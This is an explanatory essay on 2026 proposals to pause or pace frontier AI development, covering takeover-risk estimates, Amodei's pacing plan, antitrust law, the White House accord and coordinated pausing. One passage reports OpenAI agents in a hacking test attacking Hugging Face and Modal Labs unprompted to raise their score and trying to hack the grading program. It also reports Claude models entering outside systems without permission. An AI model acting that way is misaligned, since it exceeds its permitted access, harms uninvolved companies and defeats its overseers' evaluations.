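Eli Lifland, a co-author, puts the chance that the deal will collapse or be badly weakened within five years at roughly 35 to 40 per cent, with wide margins of error. At a constant rate, that is about 9 per cent a year. The deal would then have a 39 per cent chance of lasting ten years, as Plan A requires, but only a 6 per cent chance of lasting thirty. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, the deal would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 55 per cent chance of lasting thirty, and a long shutdown would look much more practical.

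These numbers are a problem for Plan A too. From its modelling, the team estimates that the deal has about a 50 per cent chance of dissolving or degrading significantly by 2040. They think a collapse would do less harm after several years of research with stronger systems than after the same years with frozen ones. The extra chips and wider knowledge would reduce that advantage, so much depends on whether governments really destroyed the new data centres.

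Beliefs about alignment matter just as much. Plan A is more attractive to people who think developers can build expert-level systems safely and that those systems would speed up the research. Anyone who expects such systems to be dangerous, or of little help, has reason to prefer Plan S. Plan S is also simpler, because regulators mostly have to refuse further increases. Under Plan A, they must keep judging which safety cases are good enough while companies push for the next increase, and one bad decision could be fatal. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, a discussion from September 2026, one participant thought political momentum already favoured a shutdown.

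Some people want a longer halt so that humans can become more intelligent first. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter suggested that humanity should use biology or technology to do this, and leave decisions about superintelligence to wiser successors. A co-author replied that a large rise in intelligence across the whole population would be almost impossible within 30 years and unlikely within 60. Lifland estimates that few deals would last that long. A contributor from Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario, proposed heavily restricting the supply of chips while research on algorithms continued, which might by itself gain 15 to 30 years.

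Lifland's preferred version of Plan S is close to Plan A. It differs in practice in that governments would first stop for at least three to five years, rather than about one, and then let capability rise to expert level and beyond much more slowly.

### The odds the authors give

Lifland compared Plan A with the other paths the United States might take from 2029. The first two columns of figures are his rough estimates of how each path would turn out, and the last shows the range of five authors' estimates.

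| Path | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Plan B: sabotage China's AI projects and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Plan C: the leading laboratory spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
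| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The five authors consider Plan A unlikely, and all of them rate Plan D the most likely path. But by Lifland's figures, if campaigners moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall risk of an AI takeover would fall by almost five percentage points.

The estimates are unstable, however. In July the authors gave Plan A "or something like it" a 5 to 20 per cent chance, according to 80,000 Hours, and Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe under it at about 15 per cent. Individual authors' estimates in the comparison imply a 19 to 30 per cent risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt (2025), an earlier set of plans by another of the authors, put the risk at 7 per cent under its own Plan A, which also allowed ten years for safety work. Lifland says he is confident only that Plan A ranks above Plans B, C and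 D.

AI may also reach the chosen level before governments are ready to pause. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo, testifying to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, gave about a 50 per cent chance that AI would automate all AI research by the end of 2028. The scenario's deal does not begin until 2029. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

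## Slowing down without stopping

Neither Plan A nor the draft treaty can start without a deal between the United States and China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to begin slowing down before such a deal, without stopping, and one company at a time if necessary. He calls this pacing and set it out in essays published in September and November 2026.

### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

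In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because he could not see what developers would do with the extra time. Two developments have changed his mind. In his September essay, he writes that AI has advanced far faster since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, divides this process, called recursive self-improvement, into three stages. In the first, people design the experiments, write the code and judge the results, with help from AI. In the second, AI does most of this work while people supervise. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor without human involvement. Parekh thinks the industry is in the second stage. Amodei fears that the process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems.

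The other development was the attack on Hugging Face that led OpenAI to halt training in July. A large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, was taking a test of hacking skill. The agents attacked Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to raise their score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack these companies, which had nothing to do with the task. Amodei adds that individual agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and that the group tried to hack the program grading its work.

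Nobody was hurt, and the attack did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also denies that only OpenAI has this problem. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a similar incident. These cases are good evidence that the fault is widespread. The timing of 6 to 12 months is much less certain, since it is his own estimate.

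### How pacing differs from a pause

Under pacing, companies would keep training stronger models, but would spend enough time on each one to align it and guard against misuse. Outside evaluators would confirm that the companies had done so. Amodei expects progress would "still seem fast".

In the November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that developers could not build it safely.

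The main difference is whether training is allowed by default. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep frontier training illegal until researchers had shown that it was safe, while Amodei's proposals would let training continue unless a model failed a test or its safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. But if researchers could not make the next model safe enough, a strict version of his rules would stop development until they could. Pacing would then look much like the regulatory pause that David Manheim defended in 2023.

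Anthropic has also been more open to a pause at other times. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company's in-house institute wrote in 2026 that it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In December, Amodei said that the United States should at least try to bring China into a global pause. He therefore probably objects most to a pause during which some rivals keep developing AI. But even a universal pause would delay the medical cures and economic growth he expects from AI.

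### What one company can do, and what needs others

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei suggests METR, a research institute that tests frontier models, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. This step would let rivals and governments see whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so, but it would not itself slow development.

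Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and they have since begun work. Parekh reports that in November it added several measures, which Amodei calls experiments. Anthropic is delaying its next model by at least six weeks and holding back the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. More than 100 staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who had already moved. The company has also restricted access to the computers that hold its most sensitive models.

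| Who must act | Measures | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | Evaluators, a delay to the next model, a short wait before new models help with capability research | Under way, partly as experiments |
| Rival companies | Matching evaluators, shared standards, joint limits on pace | OpenAI has promised evaluators, and companies have held talks |
| The US government | Binding rules for frontier companies, permission to coordinate | Proposed |
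| Several governments | An international agreement with means of checking it | Early talks |

Anthropic can slow down only a little on its own without falling behind its competitors. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). He says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

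### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei proposed that Congress write five principles into law. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block both release and further training inside the company.
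- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
- Once models reached set levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy them without matching gains in safety and security.

States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

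The waiting period is the most novel of the five. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He does not object to using models to write code that filters data, which AI companies have done for years. The law would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic is starting with 14 days, during which it will not use the new model for research to make future models more capable, though its safety and security teams can still use it. The company could lengthen this period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

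A wait delays progress by less than its length, because researchers can continue with the previous model. Suppose a new model would double the speed of research. In a 14-day wait, researchers would do what would have taken them 7 days with the new model, so they would fall 7 days behind. A 90-day wait would put them 45 days behind. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the delay would be nine-tenths of the wait. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when AI speeds up research the most. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be only about four such generations a year, however quickly the models worked.

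Companies might evade the rule by making many small improvements, none of them significant alone. Regulators would need to measure the total gain since the last waiting period, and companies would dispute those measurements.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if AI escaped human control after six more generations of models, the waits would gain at most 84 days. On the same assumptions, the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, though research with older models would reduce that gain. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's institute has argued that a company pausing alone would mainly change who is in front.

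### How rivals responded

Some of the industry already favoured slowing down. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). When Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September, Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access.

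Parekh reports that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train frontier models, disagreed. President Trump soon dismissed fears of AI as a hoax.

These endorsements did not commit anyone to a particular speed. The most specific commitment was to embedded evaluators, who can observe how fast a company is moving but cannot slow it down.

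### Why an agreement might be illegal

A company that slows down on its own runs little risk under antitrust law, but companies that agree to slow down together may break it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh such an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output.

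Felstead warns that a court might view an agreement to hold back better AI models like an agreement among four bakeries to bake less bread, which would leave customers with less to buy and probably raise prices. Safety might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

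Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with frontier AI, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on third parties. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

The legal risk depends on how companies coordinate. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause and notify other developers. The other developers would then pause work on similar models until researchers had dealt with the danger. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, there would be little legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be riskier, and a formal agreement between the companies would be riskiest. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a slowdown credible would also help a plaintiff prove that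 the companies had made an agreement.

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, treats the essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. The complaint cites no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

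Amodei had written that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and its policy chief confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead. But they still have to prove an agreement to restrict output, and companies can discuss evaluators or safety standards without making one.

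Amodei's proposed waiver would be narrow, and he wants the government to mediate. A group of senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called that request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse".

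The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for everything they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. An American waiver would not cover Europe, which has no equivalent authority the companies could ask for one, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

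Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. He thinks a law requiring developers to stop at set levels of capability would be a cleaner solution, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Amodei's five principles would have the same advantage, since each company would slow down because the law required it and the companies would not need to agree on a pace among themselves.

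### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for his own AI company. As Mascellino describes it, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

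1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any risk that it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Companies should also prevent models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
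4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of the four layers limits the pace of development. The accord has no waiting period or cap on training, and it doesn't let outside auditors block a model. A board committee could delay one, but a board could do that already. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which might eventually become law.

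The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Amodei later cited it as support for his first step, because it endorses outside evaluation across the industry. The accord gives much less support to his second step, which requires limits on the rate of progress.

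### Whether companies can set their own pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. He notes that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires banks to admit them and governments can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who work at Anthropic's invitation have no such backing. They would also need salaries close to those of the company's engineers, or many would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He cites another critic's view that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time.

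The November essay answers part of this criticism, because Amodei wants the law to require evaluators and to let testers block dangerous models. Congress would still have to decide who paid the evaluators and whether they could later work for the companies they had inspected. Until it acts, Karpf's criticism applies fully to the voluntary arrangements and to the White House accord. On the day the companies signed the accord, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

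Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he says is winning the race. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would stay ahead. Amodei himself presents it as an advantage that companies could coordinate their pace without losing their commercial position. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's public share sale, which went ahead in November. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

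A rule can benefit a company and still be worth having, and Anthropic's recent measures do have some drawbacks for it. Investors seem not to have minded, since Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the November announcement. Earlier that month, an outside group said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as in the previous year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). That finding came before the six-week delay and the 14-day wait, so it does not show whether they work, but it suggests that Amodei's September essay had not slowed his own company.

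Amodei defends staying at the frontier with a theory he calls the "Race to the Top". If Anthropic adopts a good safety practice and job candidates choose the company because of it, other companies have a reason to copy the practice. He concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. He also accepts that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, which weakens the case for trying to stay ahead. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate.

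Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei merely asserts that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but he doubts that good management and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence. If he is right, a slower pace would help only if researchers used the time to find better methods, and companies would need to stop if researchers found none.

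Some critics would take the decision away from the companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would have no commercial interest in what it decided, but it would need governments to enforce its decisions.

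## Whether the coordination matters more than the time

Some supporters value a pause mainly for the coordination it would require, and less for the extra months. Before rival developers and governments could stop together, they would have to declare their compute, admit inspectors, agree on which abilities are too dangerous and tell one another about accidents. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would have a similar benefit, because they would build trust between rivals without gaining any time.

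Few people say outright that the coordination matters more than the time. Chang Sun of OpenAI comes close in the public comments on a July 2026 staff letter, calling it "inherently valuable to build international governance mechanisms". Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026) that a company could pause alone at once, but that this "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing". All three also want the mechanisms because these could slow development later, so none of them treats time as unimportant.

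### How shared knowledge could change the race

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, no matter what the others do. Only an enforced agreement helps in that case. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), thinks the race may be closer to a stag hunt, where hunters who trust one another catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects the others to leave goes after a hare.

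Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country rushes to superintelligence and gets there first, 60 per cent if the rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. You would rush if the rival were rushing, but rushing would add 40 percentage points of risk if the rival were waiting.

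Waiting is then the better choice for a government unless it thinks a world led by its rival would be little better than extinction. Suppose a world the government's own country leads is worth 1, a world the rival leads is worth r, extinction is worth 0, and mutual restraint leads to a world worth halfway between the first two. Rushing against a patient rival is worth 0.5, and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + r)/2. Waiting is worth more whenever r is above about 0.11, so the government should wait even if it thinks a world led by its rival would be only an eighth as good as one led by its own country.

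In a race like this, both sides may wait if each reliably knows that the other is waiting. Monitoring would provide that knowledge, so it would be useful even if nobody ever ordered a halt. Without it, a government that assumes its rival will cheat has reason to cheat first. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed the staff letter, expects coordination to become possible once people in both countries see that everyone else wants to slow down too. But inspectors cannot change the mind of a leader who does not believe in the danger, and Carlsmith adds that such a leader would race regardless and would not even want an agreement.

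### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), designed a scheme for the companies themselves. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer treats similar models the same way, restricts access to any that customers already use, and stops publishing related research.
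3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

Unlike a regulatory pause, the scheme lets development continue until a model fails a test, so the testing and the warning system might stay in use for years without a halt. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

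| Version | How rivals learn of a failed test | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer publishes its results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developer tells them | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | A shared auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
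| Legal requirement | A regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

"Coordinated Pausing" (2023) describes the voluntary version as the weakest and says the law should eventually require pausing. Until then, it favours the mutual auditor, which it suggests companies might accept. It considered ARC Evals, now called METR, the only organisation that could do the job at the time.

Coordinated pausing might have changed the response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a hacking benchmark when the agents broke out, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI halted alone, but under coordinated pausing its rivals would also have stopped work on similar models until somebody had explained the failure.

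It is unclear, though, whether the rivals' models would have counted as similar. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they have not settled how to measure similarity or how dangerous a model must be to fail. Companies that signed up without settling these questions would have to argue about them during an emergency. A leading developer could also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its competitors back, and a trailing one could do it to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hope that open testing and whistleblowers would make this risky.

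They suggest that extra time for safety research may be one of the scheme's main benefits, since researchers could study real models with dangerous abilities. They do not put coordination first. They acknowledged in 2023 that they had no empirical evidence for any of the benefits.

### Building the option before anyone needs it

In Anthropic's June report, Favaro and Clark propose preparing for a pause without starting one. By May 2026, Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software. Favaro and Clark worry that if AI systems come to build their own successors, rare faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next. They want developers and governments to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" before they need it.

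That option would require well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree beforehand on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who rules on disputes. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can build such a system, but note that earlier ones took decades, which they think is too long for AI. Anthropic promised research on verification and a series of meetings with policymakers, civil society and other companies.

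Many journalists reported this as a demand to stop. The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) appeared within a day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, also wrote that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* was more accurate, reporting that frontier companies "should be ready to slow down". Favaro and Clark do not ask anyone to stop now, and The Straits Times article quotes their sentence about the option. The stronger headlines still had some basis, since Favaro and Clark write that slowing AI would "likely be a good thing" if anyone could do it effectively.

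The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. Its signatories asked Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the speed of automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures that day, 47 per cent of them from Anthropic staff, and more than 1,300 a week later. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI had helped with the wording, as Axios reports.

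Dawn Song of Meta wrote in the signatories' comments that deciding to use such tools would need much stronger evidence than building them, but that nobody could safely invent them during a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who also signed, did not know what form the tools should take. The letter contains no design, so signing it does not commit anyone to a particular treaty, threshold or inspector.

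### Separating the two kinds of value

A simple sum separates the value of the time from the value of the coordination:

Value of a pause = (months gained × worth of a month) + worth of the institutions that outlast it − costs

The following figures are invented, only to show how the terms interact. Suppose an extra month of safety work is worth 2 points. If developers halt for six months, they gain 12 points, but the overhang later cancels half of that and the pause's downsides take away another 4, leaving a net gain of 2 points and no institutions. Now suppose governments instead set up a monitoring regime that never halts anything and has downsides worth 3 points. It has a 25 per cent chance of making possible a later twelve-month pause, worth 2 points a month after subtracting that pause's own downsides, so the chance is worth 6 points. Early warning of accidents adds 1 more, for a net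 gain of 4 points.

| | Six-month halt that leaves nothing behind | Monitoring regime that never halts anything |
|---|---|---|
| Months gained × worth of a month | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 |
| Worth of lasting institutions | 0 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Costs | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 4 |

The regime comes out ahead even if the later pause never happens, just as insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down. But 6 of its 7 points come from time it might gain later. If the chance of using the later pause were 5 per cent, the regime's total would fall to −0.8. So the case for coordination still rests mostly on gaining time, except where monitoring alone reduces racing, as it might in a stag hunt.

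Time may also be worth more than the coordination-first view implies. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75 per cent of people die each year and that dangers other than AI have an annual 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation. If safe superintelligence would remove both, delay is still worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He expects safety research to achieve this easily for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation assumes that everyone obeys the pause and that it has no side effects.

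The institutions could also turn out to be harmful, which would reduce the value of a pause. Carlsmith's greatest worry about international restraint is that it would concentrate power, especially if countries merged their AI projects or one country enforced the rules through military dominance. He finds the surveillance needed to police research even more frightening than controls on chips. Expiry dates and several independent oversight bodies might reduce the danger, but expiry dates would also make the institutions less durable, and their durability is what makes them valuable under the coordination-first argument.

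### Whether the institutions need a pause

A pause deserves credit only for institutions that would not exist without it, and people are already trying to build some of the needed institutions while training continues. Anthropic has given its evaluators access. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers asked frontier companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with jointly negotiated terms that outsiders can verify. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), an American policy group, disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive but favoured "no-regrets" steps, which strengthen institutions whatever the date. Declaring chips and reporting accidents do not require anyone to stop training either.

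A halt would prove that rivals can stop together, which they cannot know until they have done it. Inspectors who have never watched a real stop may also miss something obvious. An agreed rehearsal of a few weeks might supply much of this proof with far less disruption than a long pause. A complete halt is easier to check than a rule that allows some training and forbids the rest, which is why Plan A starts with one. Arrangements can also weaken if they go unused. Alaga and Schuett, for example, expect public pressure on companies to fade if pauses are rare.

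However, the institutions that confirm a halt may not be the ones needed to approve new models afterwards. Inspectors can confirm that nobody is training a new model without learning how anyone's models work, but examiners would have to see a developer's most valuable secrets to approve its next model. Carlsmith points out that the United States would expect an international body with Chinese staff to leak those secrets, and that any leak would help covert projects catch up. Even a well-verified pause could therefore end without a trusted system for approving new models. Carlsmith would prefer rules that apply again at each new level of capability to a single pause followed by a return to the race.

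### Whether asking for a stop helps

The July letter is evidence for asking for less. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, believes that many people would not have signed it if it had used the word "stop". Two leading companies endorsed it within a day or so, whereas none had endorsed the open letter of 2023. The congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it in August (Gottheimer 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). The comparison with 2023 is imperfect, because AI had advanced enormously since then and the Hugging Face attack had just become public. The Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition, has about a hundred times as many signatures as the July letter, so a demand to stop can evidently attract the public, but a coordinated pause also needs the companies.

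Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that mild wording hides the danger. He wanted the letter to say that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz prefers that sentence too, but supports the decision to leave it out. Soares has a point about governments, because one that has heard only of "emerging risks" has little reason to accept intrusive inspections.

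Mild wording does not prevent suspicion either. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University, a leading Chinese university, treats the June report as a call to pause and notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale days earlier. The Straits Times reported that White House officials had already accused the company of using safety to slow its rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and expresses doubt that the race can slow. A request that several competitors make together is harder to dismiss as one company's strategy, although nearly half the signatories of the July letter were from Anthropic.

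### What a failed pause would cost

Alaga and Schuett worry that if companies paused repeatedly over dangers that never appeared, people might ignore a justified warning later. They think the 2023 open letter probably contributed to a backlash against warnings of catastrophe, because sceptics saw a gap between the warnings and what models could then do. Carlsmith likewise fears that a badly run attempt to pause would polarise opinion without making AI safer. The 2023 backlash did not last, at least inside the industry, since three years later more than a thousand employees asked for the means to slow down, though nobody can tell whether the letter hastened or delayed that change.

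A pause that expires having achieved little wastes credibility, but one that collapses because a party cheated does more damage, since it confirms the expectation that others will cheat, which makes each side race. If inspectors caught the cheating early, though, the other parties might come to trust inspection more.

The invented figures, which valued the monitoring regime at 4 points, also show when risking a hasty pause makes sense. If governments had a 20 per cent chance of building the regime without a pause, a successful pause that raised the chance to 50 per cent would add 1.2 points, while a failed one that cut it to 5 per cent would lose only 0.6. If the chance were already 60 per cent, a success that raised it to 80 per cent would add 0.8 points, while a failure that cut it to 20 per cent would lose 1.6. A hasty pause therefore risks more when cooperation is already going well,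 so the September agreement between Washington and Beijing to share information on AI dangers is a reason to prepare the next step carefully.

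## The case against pausing

Many opponents of a pause are as worried about advanced AI as supporters are, but they think the kind of pause governments would actually adopt would probably make a catastrophe more likely. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued this in the 2023 debate on pausing. Governments don't pause most new technologies, so Belrose thought advocates of a moratorium should have to show that its benefits clearly outweighed its risks. Supporters would instead make companies show that their products are safe.

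### Careful developers would fall behind

A pause restrains only the developers who obey it. Belrose expected some countries to stay out, because each could gain economically and militarily by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating. The least cautious researchers would take jobs with laboratories in those countries, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories in the countries that had paused would use chips abroad, and governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. Law-abiding companies would look for loopholes, such as building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently.

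Governments might also exempt national security work from a pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that this would move AI development from civilian companies into military programmes, which would be less open, focus more on destructive uses and perhaps do less competent work on alignment.

These are mostly objections to a partial pause. A national law that covered every company would keep a careful American developer from falling behind a careless one at home, but not behind one in China. A treaty could cover developers in both countries. Belrose opposes a treaty too, arguing that the global institutions enforcing it might lead to permanent tyranny.

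The objection also depends on careful developers making good use of their lead. Someone who thinks no company can align a superintelligence has little reason to care which one is ahead, but would also gain little from a pause that other developers ignored.

Rivals may not need to trust each other to stop together. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that each side can be confident that the other is also constrained. The hard part is enforcing the brakes on a government that wants to continue.

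### The position of the US government

The Trump administration's main objection to slowing down is that China would benefit. When a reporter raised the idea in September, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He acknowledged the need for some regulation but proposed no rules, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". A day later he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

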